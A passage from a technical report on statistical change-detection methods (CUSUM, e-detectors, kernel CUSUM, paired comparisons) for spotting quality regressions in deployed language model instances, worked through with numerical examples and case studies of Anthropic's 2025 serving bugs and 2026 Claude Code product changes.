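The first term is what detection requires when the change is known. The second is added because the parameters have to be learned. After m changed scores, the error in estimating one parameter is proportional to 1/√m, so in a mixture, only a fraction of the total weight, proportional to 1/√m, lies close enough to the true value to help. This reduces the evidence by (1/2) ln m for each parameter, and m is about ln γ / I when the alarm sounds.

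For an average run length of one million, ln γ is 13.8 and ln ln γ is 2.6. If we ignore the constant and keep the divergence at 0.070, the delays are:

| Unknown parameters | Extra evidence | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 197 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 215 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 290 |
| 11 | 14.4 | 402 |
| 50 | 65.6 | 1,131 |

If an operator sorts responses into twelve categories and watches for any change in their shares, there are eleven unknown parameters. The second term is then larger than the first. Halme and Koivunen also warn that this can happen. Combining the categories into one failure score reduces d from 11 to 1, and is the better choice if the change mainly affects the total number of failures. But if an update replaces one kind of failure with another, the combined score has zero divergence.

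These delays are only a rough guide. The constant does not grow with the run length, but it can be large at a run length of one million. The bound is also for the least favourable change, so a rule can do better for particular changes. The GLR matches the first two terms, as does a version of Shiryaev-Roberts that estimates the parameters separately for each starting point. The window-limited CUSUM has a simple update, but it matches only the first term, and the guaranteed bound on its extra delay grows with √(ln γ).

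Halme and colleagues improve the window-limited CUSUM for normally distributed scores on several measures by replacing the sample mean with the James-Stein estimator, which pulls all the estimates towards values chosen in advance. When there are three or more means to estimate, its total squared error is smaller on average than the sample mean's, whatever the true means are. The estimator helps most when a change affects many of the measures a little, and least when it affects only one.

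### Detecting a change without a model of the scores

The methods so far assume that the form of the score distribution is known, even if its parameters are not. This assumption is safe when each score is either 0 or 1, because the distribution then has only one parameter. But a judge's grade between 0 and 1 could have almost any distribution, so the operator may be unable to calculate a likelihood ratio.

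Shin and colleagues' e-detectors solve this by starting a new e-process, the measure of evidence used for testing after a known update, at every score. Adding up these e-processes gives a form of Shiryaev-Roberts, and taking the largest gives a form of CUSUM. In either case the result Mₙ satisfies

E∞[M_T] ≤ E∞[T]

for every stopping time T. As with the Shiryaev-Roberts rule, a threshold of A therefore guarantees an average run length of at least A.

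For grades between 0 and 1, the operator can use a bet on the mean, a form that Saha and Ramdas also use:

Lₙ = 1 + λ(Xₙ − 0.05), with 0 ≤ λ ≤ 20.

If X measures how bad a response is and its baseline mean is at most 0.05, then Lₙ averages at most 1, whatever the shape of X's distribution, and the usual update Mₙ = Lₙ(1 + Mₙ₋₁) gives a valid e-detector. With λ = 2.1 and scores of 0 and 1, Lₙ equals 3 for a failure and 0.895 for a success, which are the likelihood ratios in the running example. The same calculation therefore protects against false alarms for a much wider class of scores.

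It also does not slow detection in this example. Because the logarithm is concave, scores of 0 and 1 give the smallest average of ln Lₙ among all scores between 0 and 1 with the same mean. If the mean rises to 0.15, the average gain is therefore still at least 0.070 per response. A mixture over several values of λ covers other sizes of change.

The scores must also lie within known limits, and their mean, given everything seen so far, must stay at or below 0.05 until the change. They need not be independent or have the same distribution throughout. An update that changes the spread of the grades but not their mean would go undetected. The bounds on delay, unlike the false-alarm guarantee, also assume regular behaviour after the change, typically that the scores are independent and come from one distribution.

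Shin and colleagues tested the method on the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average had been −1 or lower. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned. Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev-Roberts form for such data because CUSUM is never faster at the same threshold, and lowering CUSUM's threshold safely requires a good model of the baseline.

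### Kernel CUSUM

An e-detector for the mean still requires the operator to choose a number that matters. Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, instead compare incoming data with stored reference data, using a similarity function k like the one in Gao and colleagues' test of whole responses. In the simplest form of this idea, the operator takes two new responses, x and x′, and two stored ones, y and y′, and calculates

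h = k(x, x′) + k(y, y′) − k(x, y′) − k(x′, y).

The average of h is the distance that Gao and colleagues measure, so it is zero if nothing has changed. The operator subtracts a small allowance δ from each h and keeps a running total of the results, resetting it to zero whenever it becomes negative, as in CUSUM. The allowance makes the total drift downwards on a healthy instance.

The allowance brings back the original tuning problem, because the total will not drift upwards after a change whose average h is below δ. The method is also slower than CUSUM where a likelihood ratio is available. On the scores of the running example, with k equal to 1 for matching scores and 0 otherwise, h averages 0.02 after the change. Even with the best allowance, this simple form of the method would take about 5,400 responses to detect the change, compared with 197 for CUSUM. Comparing larger groups of responses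 uses the data better but takes more computation.

Kernel methods therefore suit text better, since no one can write down the likelihood ratio for it. They still need many healthy responses, and *An Evaluation of Real-time Adaptive Sampling Change Point Detection Algorithm using KCUSUM* (2024) notes that the user must choose the kernel, k.

### When the baseline is also unknown

Xie et al. and Kartzman et al. treat the baseline as known because an operator usually has plenty of data from before the change. A newly deployed instance has no such data, so its operator must first estimate the healthy failure rate.

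If the true rate is 5%, an estimate from 1,000 responses has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. Suppose the estimate is one standard error too low, at 4.3%. A CUSUM for detecting a rise to 15%, with a threshold that appears to give an average run length of exactly one million, would then have an average run length of only about 170,000. With 10,000 responses, an estimate one standard error too low would still reduce the average run length to about 560,000.

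The operator can guard against this by using an upper confidence limit as the baseline instead of the estimate. With 50 failures in 1,000 responses, the one-sided 95% limit is about 6.1%. Against that baseline, a rise to 15% has a divergence of 0.050, so detection takes about 277 responses instead of 197. The false-alarm guarantee holds if the true baseline failure rate is below the limit.

Alternatively, a GLR can estimate both rates from the stream itself. For each possible change point, it compares the rate before, p̂₁, and the rate after, p̂₂, with the rate p̂ for the whole stream:

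n₁ D(p̂₁ ‖ p̂) + n₂ D(p̂₂ ‖ p̂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of responses before and after. This avoids relying on one early estimate, but there is a limit to how much evidence it can collect. As changed responses accumulate, the overall rate approaches the new rate, and the evidence approaches n₁ times the divergence of the old rate from the new one. If few healthy responses came before the change, even an endless stream of changed ones cannot make up for them.

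The table shows how many responses the rule typically needs at a threshold of 13.8, which is a lenient choice for a GLR.

| Healthy responses before the change | Delay for a rise to 15% | Delay for a rise to 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | not detectable | not detectable |
| 300 | 2,200 | not detectable |
| 1,000 | 276 | not detectable |
| 10,000 | 203 | 2,140 |
| Baseline known | 197 | 1,710 |

An operator should therefore let a new instance run for a while before updating it, or accept that only large changes will be detectable. At 200 responses a day, it takes about ten days to collect the 2,000 healthy responses needed to detect a later rise to 8%.

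Romano and colleagues used simulations to compare two versions of FOCuS, one with a fixed baseline learned from 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training scores and one that keeps updating its baseline estimate as it runs. The change came after 100,000 scores. The running estimate was much better when the training set was small. With 100,000 training scores, the fixed baseline was better for very small changes and the running estimate was slightly better for larger ones.

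In a separate simulation of 100 parallel streams, one stream changed by one standard deviation. Estimating each baseline from 500 scores increased a competing method's detection delay from 36 to 131 scores. FOCuS's delay increased only from 25 to 27 scores when running estimates replaced known baselines.

Another approach is to compare two adjacent windows that move along the stream. *Online change-point detection with kernels* (Ferrari, Richard and colleagues, 2020) estimates the ratio between the distributions of scores in two consecutive intervals, so it needs neither distribution in advance. The weakness of moving windows is that they discard older responses. With two adjacent windows of 500 responses each, the GLR evidence typically peaks at 14.5 for a rise to 15%, just above 13.8, but at only 1.9 for a rise to 8%. In both cases, the evidence then declines as changed responses fill the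 older window too, until the new failure rate becomes the baseline.

Saha and Ramdas give an e-detector that keeps a false-alarm guarantee when the baseline is unknown. For every possible baseline, it calculates a Shiryaev-Roberts sum of the evidence against that baseline, and it raises an alarm only when the smallest of these sums reaches A. The true baseline is one of those considered, so the average run length to a false alarm is at least A. If the change comes after many more than ln A scores, the delay is close to the usual ln A / I. A change at the first score is impossible to detect, because such a stream counts as unchanged.

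The operator can detect such an immediate change only with outside information. If an older instance handles similar requests, the operator can pair each of its responses with one from the new instance and test whether the two streams have the same distribution. Shin and colleagues show how to turn this kind of betting test into an e-detector that needs no estimate of either baseline. The method assumes that the two streams have the same distribution until something changes, which randomly assigning requests can help ensure. An alarm shows that the instances now differ, but not which one changed.

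## Scores that depend on one another and baselines that drift

On live traffic, a score often depends on the scores before it, and a healthy instance's failure rate can rise and fall with the requests it receives. A monitor designed for independent scores and a constant baseline can mistake either for the effect of an update. Comparing two instances that receive similar requests helps with this problem, which more baseline data can't solve.

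### Where the dependence comes from

If a model misunderstands a file in the third turn of a conversation, it will probably fail in the fourth and fifth too. Users often resend a request after a bad answer, and a request that has failed once is more likely than average to fail again. An agent with memory can store a wrong fact and repeat it for weeks. Requests during office hours differ from those at night, so the failure rate follows a daily cycle. Users may also stop asking for things the model does badly.

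Xie describes such a system with one formula. The response to a prompt Pₜ follows a distribution

Qₜ(· | Pₜ, past),

where the past includes all earlier prompts, responses and feedback. Qₜ depends on the model, its sampling settings and its retrieval system, while Pₜ may itself depend on the past. The scores can therefore change because Qₜ changes or because the prompts do, and an operator looking for the effects of an update wants to detect only the change in Qₜ. Xie's article proposes this way of setting up the problem but does not test a monitor on data.

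### How clusters cause false alarms

Suppose the correlation between successive scores in the running example is 0.5 and halves with each further step. A healthy instance still fails on 5% of responses overall, but it fails on 52.5% of those that follow a failure and 2.5% of those that follow a success.

Such clusters make the total number of failures much more variable. The long-run variance equals the variance of a single score multiplied by

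1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …) = 1 + 2(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 3,

where ρₕ is the correlation between scores h steps apart. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) uses the same factor to estimate how far dependence inflates the variance of a CUSUM test.

To roughly estimate how much this raises the false alarm rate, we can treat the CUSUM total as a diffusion, a continuous random path, with the same drift but three times the variance. This divides the exponent in the bound e^b by three. The textbook threshold of 13.8, meant to allow one false alarm per million responses, then allows about one per hundred, since e^4.6 ≈ 100.

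That estimate is too pessimistic because it ignores a constant factor. A fuller calculation for these clustered scores gives an average run length of about 6,000 responses, compared with 30 million for independent scores. At 200 responses a day, the operator would still get a false alarm about once a month.

The false-alarm guarantee no longer applies, because after a failure the average likelihood ratio is not 1 but

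0.525 × 3 + 0.475 × 0.895 = 2.0.

Studies of other detectors have found the same problem. *The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length* (1996) shows that the average run length of a CUSUM variant falls as positive correlation rises. In the simulations of *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024), a detector designed for independent data always raised an alarm when run without adjustment on data with autocorrelated noise.

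### Conditional likelihood ratios

The most direct remedy is to compare the probabilities of each score given the scores before it:

Zₜ = ln [f₁(Xₜ | X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁) / f₀(Xₜ | X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁)].

In the example, only the previous score matters. If the update raises the overall failure rate to 15% and leaves the correlation at 0.5, the evidence is:

| Previous score | New score | Probability before | Probability after | Log-likelihood ratio |
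|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Failure | 2.5% | 7.5% | +1.099 |
| Success | Success | 97.5% | 92.5% | −0.053 |
| Failure | Failure | 52.5% | 57.5% | +0.091 |
| Failure | Success | 47.5% | 42.5% | −0.111 |

The first failure in a cluster counts as much as before, but later ones add very little because they are common on a healthy instance too. The ratio still averages 1 on a healthy instance regardless of what came before, so a threshold of 13.8 guarantees an average run length of at least a million.

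Detection is slower because clustered scores contain less information. After the change, the log-likelihood ratio averages 0.029 per response instead of 0.070, so the expected delay rises from 197 responses to about 470.

*Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) studies normally distributed scores in which each score equals λ times the previous one, plus a constant and independent noise. If only the constant changes, the operator can subtract λ times the previous score from each score and apply ordinary CUSUM to the remainders, which are independent. But this subtraction also removes part of the shift. With λ = 0.5, a given shift in the average score provides a third as much information as it would with independent scores of the same variance, so detection takes about three times as long.

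Polunchenko and Raghavan also let the correlation itself change. For a given average run length, they found one new value of λ at which the change was hardest to detect. CUSUM was slightly better than Shiryaev-Roberts under Pollak's criterion for all the parameters they tried.

### When the limit on delay still holds

In 1998 Tze Leung Lai extended the theory of CUSUM to dependent scores. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, review the result. Its main condition is that the average evidence after the change settles at a positive number:

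(Z_ν + … + Z_(ν+n−1)) / n → I.

This limit I replaces the KL divergence of a single score. Lai adds two conditions, which must hold for every change point and every possible past:

- The evidence must not run far ahead of its average. The probability that the total exceeds (1 + ε)In at any time in the first n scores after the change must tend to zero as n grows. No rule with an average run length of γ can then have a worst-case delay much shorter than ln γ / I.
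- The evidence must not fall far behind. The probability that its average over n scores is below I − ε must also tend to zero. CUSUM with a threshold of ln γ then comes close to the shortest possible delay when γ is large.

The clustered scores in the example meet these conditions because the influence of any one score fades quickly. The first condition can fail if an agent spends months on a single project. Suppose an update affects coding but not translation. The average evidence then settles at a nonzero value for an agent assigned to coding and at zero for an agent assigned to translation, so no single I describes both.

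The effect of an update may also grow as an agent adds mistakes to its memory. The probability of a failure then depends on how long ago the update happened, and CUSUM's one-line recursion no longer works, because the same score has a different likelihood ratio for each possible change point. Lai suggested searching only a window of recent change points. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) says it is unclear whether Lai's results apply when the ratios depend on the change point.

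Lai also proposed limiting the probability of a false alarm within any window of m scores, rather than controlling the average run length. This is useful for dependent scores because their false alarms may come in bursts that the average doesn't show. A threshold of ln(2m/α) keeps the probability at or below α. With a threshold of 12.2, the chance of a false alarm in any 1,000 responses would be at most 1%, and detection in the example would take about 415 responses.

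Tartakovsky and Veeravalli extended Shiryaev's rule, which assumes a known distribution for the change point, to dependent scores in 2005. They required the average evidence to settle at I fast enough that the last time it strays by more than ε has a finite mean, or finite higher moments. This is often hard to check. Tartakovsky (2015), in *On Asymptotic Optimality in Sequential Changepoint Detection*, proved that a weaker condition is enough, based on adding up the probabilities of straying at each time. For a small false-alarm probability α, the average delay is then approximately

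|ln α| / (I + μ),

where μ is the rate at which the probability of a still later change falls. *Asymptotic Bayesian Theory of Quickest Change Detection for Hidden Markov Models* (2016) applies this theory to scores that depend on an unobserved state, such as whether a user is working on a hard task.

The formula can greatly underestimate the delay when changes are rare. For α = 1% and one change per 10,000 responses, it gives a delay of about 156 responses in the example. But the low prior probability of a change means the rule needs another ln(10,000) = 9.2 units of evidence, so the delay is closer to 470 responses. The approximation omits this term because it does not grow as α tends to zero.

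### Simpler remedies and their costs

An operator who uses conditional ratios must model the dependence correctly. If the true correlation in the example were 0.3 instead of 0.5, new failures would follow successes more often than the model predicts, and the average run length would fall to roughly half a million. An operator who doesn't trust such a model has several alternatives.

*Detecting A Single Change-point* raises the threshold by multiplying it by the square root of the variance factor, for a statistic measured in standard deviations. On CUSUM's log-likelihood scale, the equivalent is to multiply by the factor itself, which here is 3. The operator needs only this factor, but it can be hard to estimate. The higher threshold also makes detection slower than it is with conditional ratios.

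If conversations are independent, the operator can give each one a single score, such as 1 if it contains any failure. With twenty responses per conversation, the share of conversations with a failure rises from 41% to 81% after the change. Dependence within a conversation no longer matters, but the operator has to wait for each conversation to end and no longer knows how many failures it contained. Conversations that use the same faulty document or memory are still dependent.

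| Method, applied to clustered scores | Threshold | Average run length in responses | Delay in responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CUSUM | 13.8 | about 6,000 | 197 |
| Ordinary CUSUM, threshold tripled | 41.4 | about 15 million | 590 |
| CUSUM with conditional ratios | 13.8 | at least 1 million | 470 |
| CUSUM on whole conversations | 10.8 | at least 1 million | 660 |

When the operator sends fixed test prompts, changes in what users ask don't affect the scores. Sending each prompt in a new conversation also removes the effect of earlier turns and retries. An agent with memory may still remember the tests. Testing a copy with empty memory avoids this but misses any failure caused by what the agent has stored.

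*Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* describes how to set the threshold from past traffic by repeatedly resampling data from a healthy process. If failures cluster, the operator should resample whole conversations or days, because resampling single scores would break up the clusters. The records must also cover a long enough period to include rare bursts of failures. Two hundred similar instances, each with 200 scored responses a day, produce a million scores in 25 days, but that may be too short a period to include a rare event that affects them all.

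The e-detector for graded scores remains valid when scores depend on one another if the operator replaces the constant 5% limit in its bet with an upper limit on the mean given past scores, and sets that limit before seeing each score. With clustered failures, the limit must rise to 52.5% after a failure, which lowers the largest permitted λ from 20 to 1/0.525 ≈ 1.9. For scores of 0 and 1, the mean determines the whole distribution, so the operator needs as much knowledge for this method as for a conditional likelihood ratio.

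The operator could bet only on the first response of each conversation, which has a mean of 5% if the conversations are independent. Detection would then take about 154 conversations, or 3,100 responses, because the monitor would use only one in every 20 responses.

### Separating a changed model from changed traffic

Even if scores are independent, a change in traffic can look like a change in the model. Suppose 80% of requests are easy and fail 2.5% of the time, while 20% are hard and fail 15% of the time. The overall failure rate is 5%. If a new customer raises the share of hard requests to 60%, the failure rate rises to 10% even though the model has not changed. The ordinary CUSUM would drift upwards and typically raise an alarm after a little over 1,000 responses.

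Changing traffic can also hide a harmful update. If an update doubles the failure rates on both easy and hard requests, and users respond by no longer sending hard ones, the overall failure rate can stay at 5%.

A daily cycle can cause false alarms even when the average is correct. Suppose a healthy instance fails on 3% of responses at night and 7% during the day. With the textbook threshold, the daytime rate produces a false alarm about every 70,000 responses, or about every six minutes at 200 responses a second.

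The operator can reduce these problems by using a separate baseline for each type of request. The likelihood ratio would compare the new failure rate with 2.5% for an easy request and with 15% for a hard one. The average ratio on a healthy instance is then 1 for each type, so the false-alarm guarantee holds for any mix of types, even one that depends on earlier answers. But the types have to reflect what makes requests difficult. If hard requests become harder still, the monitor will count the extra failures as evidence that the model has changed.

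Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) study a medical version of this problem in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*. A hospital algorithm predicts which patients will become seriously ill without extra treatment. Doctors treat those at high risk, which may prevent the illness and make a correct prediction look wrong. If the hospital checks the algorithm only on untreated patients, it sees mostly low-risk cases, and the mix changes as doctors' trust in the algorithm changes.

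Feng and colleagues monitor how often untreated patients with the same predicted risk become ill, instead of the overall error rate. They prove that an ordinary monitoring method remains valid if, given the prediction and past data, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how the patient would fare without it. The method also works if, at each level of predicted risk, the difference between untreated patients and the rest stays constant over time, because this bias cancels when the monitor compares rates over time. In their simulations, monitoring the overall error rate without adjusting for treatment could greatly delay detection.

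An operator of a language model faces a similar problem if users rate only some responses. The ratings can still reveal a change if users' bias in choosing which responses to rate stays constant for each type of request. An update that makes errors harder to notice would change that bias.

### Comparing updated instances with older ones

During a staged update, the instances still running the old version can serve as a control group. If the operator assigns requests at random and pairs responses that the two groups gave at about the same time, a change in traffic should affect both groups equally.

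Only pairs in which exactly one instance fails provide evidence about which instance is worse. If the update has had no effect, either instance is equally likely to be the one that failed, whatever the failure rate at that hour. If the updated instance fails on 15% of responses and the older one on 5%, the updated instance is the one that failed in 77% of these pairs.

With independent responses and a 1% lifetime limit on false alarms, detection takes about 161 pairs, each with one response from the updated instance and one from the older one. The test with a known baseline needs only 66 responses, all from the updated instance, but the paired comparison does not require the operator to estimate the baseline or model the daily cycle. If failures cluster within conversations, the operator should assign and pair whole conversations. With twenty responses per conversation and the same scoring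 as before, detection takes about 30 pairs of conversations.

The comparison works only if the update is the only systematic difference between the groups. It can fail for several reasons:

- The operator updates one region or customer first, so the groups receive different requests. Sticky routing, which keeps sending a user to the same instance, can preserve such a difference.
- Users who get a bad answer from an updated instance retry on an older one, which then receives more hard requests.
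- Both groups share a memory or document store. Mistakes written by updated agents can then make the older ones fail too.
- The updated group is small and lightly loaded, so its responses may differ for reasons unrelated to the update.

Comparing updated instances with a control group of older ones can't detect a change that affects both groups equally, such as a fault in a shared safety classifier, so the operator also needs to monitor the actual failure rate. Once every instance has the update, there is no control group unless the operator keeps a few older instances running and sends them traffic.

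### Agents that are supposed to change

A fixed baseline works poorly for agents that learn during use. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that used GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, and stored answers in a searchable memory. The simulation used fifty questions, forty with fixed correct answers and ten whose correct answers changed from time to time. In each round, every agent asked another agent five questions and could store the replies.

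Agents that kept their first answers soon fell to about 20% accuracy, no better than chance, on the ten changing questions. Agents that favoured newer information did much better, but their behaviour kept changing as they learned.

Helm and colleagues summarised the whole group's behaviour as one number per round and raised an alarm when it was too many standard deviations from its average over a reference period. When the reference period was fixed at rounds 100 to 300, the number gradually moved outside the limits and caused repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning. When the reference period was always the latest 200 rounds, the number mostly stayed within the limits. But an adaptive baseline like this can absorb a gradual harmful change along with legitimate learning.

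Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every harmful drift, but they have not proved this in general. Their mathematical analysis of adaptive baselines assumes that the group's normal behaviour is independent from round to round and has a constant distribution, which they acknowledge was not true in the simulations. They also used data from later rounds to calculate each round's number, so the method would need changes before it could monitor agents live.

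Whether a fixed baseline penalises learning depends partly on the score. The simulated monitor measured any change in behaviour, including improvements. Agents with either kind of memory answered the forty questions whose answers did not change almost perfectly, so a fixed baseline for accuracy on those questions would not have penalised learning. An operator could score the other ten questions against an answer key, but someone would have to keep it up to date.

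## Changed and unchanged instances behind one endpoint

Comparing updated instances with older ones requires knowing which instance gave each response. Customers rarely know this. Providers can look it up, but they may track only one failure rate for the whole endpoint, or group their logs by a property unrelated to the fault. In either case, the observer sees responses from changed and unchanged instances mixed together, which hides the change.

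### How mixing dilutes the evidence

Suppose that a share s of requests, chosen at random, reaches changed instances. The endpoint's scores then follow the distribution

(1 − s) f₀ + s f₁.

In the running example the pooled failure rate is 5% plus s times ten percentage points, so the shift shrinks in proportion to s. The KL divergence shrinks faster. The probability ratio of a pooled score is

1 + s(Λ − 1),

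where Λ is the ratio for a changed instance, 3 for a failure and 0.895 for a success. For small s, the logarithm of this is about s(Λ − 1) − s²(Λ − 1)²/2. On healthy traffic Λ − 1 averages zero; let V be the average of its square. On the mixed traffic Λ − 1 averages sV, so the divergence is

I(s) ≈ s × sV − s²V/2 = s²V/2.

In the example, V = 0.05 × 2² + 0.95 × 0.105² = 0.21, which gives I(s) ≈ 0.105s². Halving the affected share therefore quadruples the number of requests needed. The approximation is accurate only for small shares. At s = 1 it gives 0.105 instead of the true 0.070.

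A monitor applied only to the changed instances measures the full divergence of 0.070 but receives just a fraction s of the requests. Its delay, counted in requests to the whole endpoint, therefore grows as 1/s instead of 1/s².

A better detection rule can't recover much of this loss. *Quickest Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks With Unlabeled Samples* (Sun and Zou, 2022) studies a centre that receives one reading from every sensor at each step, in scrambled order, after one sensor has changed. Sun and Zou prove that when false alarms must be very rare, the shortest worst-case delay is about ln γ divided by the divergence between two mixtures, each averaged over all possible orders. A CUSUM built on those mixtures achieves this delay. For 125 identical servers with one changed, the divergence is about 0.00084 per round of 125 scores, compared with 0.070 if the scores were labelled. The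 unlabelled figure is almost exactly what the formula gives for random routing with s = 0.8%, so knowing that one score in every round comes from the changed server barely helps.

Experiments on language models show the same weakness. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed responses from full-precision and quantized versions of Llama 70B models, then applied Gao and colleagues' test of whole responses. When 20% of the responses came from the quantized version, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, which is its false-positive rate.

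### When dilution costs less

The s² rule assumes that the changed instance mostly gives responses that a healthy one also gives. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) prove in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* that the number of responses needed can grow as only about 1/s if the changed model often produces outputs that the baseline almost never does, because a single such output is strong evidence even among many ordinary ones.

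The audit asks an endpoint for random numbers or strings and counts responses that are very untypical of the claimed model. In mixtures of different commercial models, detecting substitution of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of responses typically took about 64, 32, 16 and 8 queries, in proportion to 1/s, where s is the substituted share. Detection meant reaching an AUC of 0.95, a far looser criterion than one false alarm per million. Mixtures of one model at two temperatures followed the 1/s² rule instead. The audit could not reliably separate 54 of the 272 pairs of models because they were too similar. An updated instance usually resembles its predecessor closely, so the more pessimistic 1/s² rule is the safer assumption.

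*API-TAIL* (2026) supports this with an audit that uses a local copy of an open-weight model to measure how improbable each returned text is. The audit adjusts one temperature for the whole batch, to allow for harmless differences in how honest providers serve the model, and then counts the responses that remain highly improbable. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, it detected three substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B in 73% to 100% of trials. It detected the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, in 0% to 69% of trials, depending on who served it and under what settings. Honest endpoints failed up to 6.9% of audits, which is too many for a test that an operator repeats every hour.

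### Three bugs at Anthropic in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users began to report that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the first reports from ordinary variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. It traced the problem to three separate bugs.

| Bug | Period | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to servers set up for very long inputs | August 5 to September 4 | Sonnet 4 |
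| Misconfigured servers on Google's TPU chips | August 25 to September 2 | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler bug in token selection | from August 25–26; rolled back September 4–12 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The first bug initially misrouted 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased that share, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. The share also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

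Anthropic's routing was sticky, so once a request went to the wrong server, later requests in the same exchange were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, though the share of requests misrouted was much smaller, even in the worst hour.

The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, or an obvious syntax error in code.

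The third bug came from an attempt to fix another. Anthropic's software computed token probabilities in 16-bit arithmetic, but the compiler converted some operations to 32-bit, so different parts of the system could pick different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it in August 2025, when they thought they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Even turning on debugging tools could change the method's behaviour, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

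Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company diagnosed the problem gradually. The log listed two bugs on September 9, and on September 12 it added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second bug. The full account of three bugs followed on September 17.

Anthropic gave several reasons why it was slow to detect the bugs. Its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports did not suggest a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately linked them to the load-balancing change. The company has promised more sensitive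 evaluations that run continuously on production systems.

### What separate monitoring could have gained

Anthropic's account gives no failure rates, so this illustrative calculation assumes that the right servers fail on 5% of requests and the wrong ones on 15%. It allows only one false alarm per 100 million requests, because an endpoint handles far more traffic than one instance. The textbook CUSUM threshold is then ln(100,000,000) = 18.4.

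| Share of requests affected | Pooled failure rate | Requests needed, pooled monitor | Requests to the whole endpoint, monitor of affected servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 5.018% | 54 million | 146,000 |
| 0.8% | 5.08% | 2.7 million | 33,000 |
| 16% | 6.6% | 7,500 | 1,600 |
| 100% | 15% | 262 | 262 |

The separate monitor always needs about 262 responses from the affected servers. If those servers handle 0.8% of requests, the endpoint must receive about 33,000 requests to produce that many. If the operator scores 10,000 randomly chosen Sonnet 4 responses a day, the separate monitor raises an alarm after a little over three days, while the pooled monitor takes nine months. The bug ran for 24 days before the load-balancing change made it worse.

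The textbook threshold exaggerates the difference because it is further from the exact threshold when shifts are small. With exact thresholds, the pooled monitor would still need more than thirty times as many requests as the separate one, about 820,000 compared with 26,000.

In practice the pooled monitor would do worse than either figure suggests. It has to be tuned to a rise of 0.08 percentage points, and estimating the baseline to within a quarter of that takes about 1.2 million healthy responses. Small changes in traffic would also distort its results. In the earlier example of easy and hard requests, increasing the share of hard ones from 20% to 20.6% changes the pooled rate as much as the bug does. The CUSUM from the running example, tuned to a rise to 15%, would not drift upward even at the 16% share, because it does so only when the failure rate is above 9.2%.

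An operator can divide the traffic into server pools and monitor each one separately without causing more false alarms. Each request counts in only one monitor, so if all the monitors use the same threshold, the endpoint as a whole still has at most about one false alarm per 100 million requests.

Sticky routing can give customers some of the same advantage. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, a customer who sends 200 test prompts in separate sessions will probably reach a wrong server at least once, but should expect fewer than two responses from it. If each session stays on one server, the customer can instead treat every session as a stream. On average, one session in 125 would reach a wrong server, and its responses would show the full rise to 15%. Testing 125 sessions with 262 prompts each again takes about 33,000 requests, which a large customer could afford.

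The choice of score also affects how much pooling delays detection. For the second bug, an operator could have counted English answers containing unexpected Thai or Chinese characters. Suppose healthy servers produce such an answer once in a million responses and faulty ones once in a hundred. With 0.8% of traffic affected, a pooled monitor would need about 67,000 requests to detect the fault and a separate one about 28,000. Pooling would then multiply the number of requests needed by 2.4 instead of more than 80, as Zhang and colleagues' result predicts. Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process after the incident.

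### Three product changes in March and April 2026

The next series of complaints concerned Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic attributed the problems to three product changes and said the API was not affected.

The first was the lower default reasoning effort, which Anthropic introduced on March 4 because long thinking times made the interface appear frozen. It affected users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default, and ended on April 7.

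On March 26 Anthropic changed how it handled Claude sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The deletions also prevented the system from reusing stored computations, which Anthropic believes made some users reach their usage limits sooner. Two unrelated experiments made the problem hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed it on April 10.

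The third change was the length limit in the system prompt, which lasted from April 16 to April 20 and also affected Opus 4.7.

Anthropic writes that the total effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation because each change "affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule". At first, neither its evaluations nor internal use reproduced the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* adds that employees were using different builds from customers.

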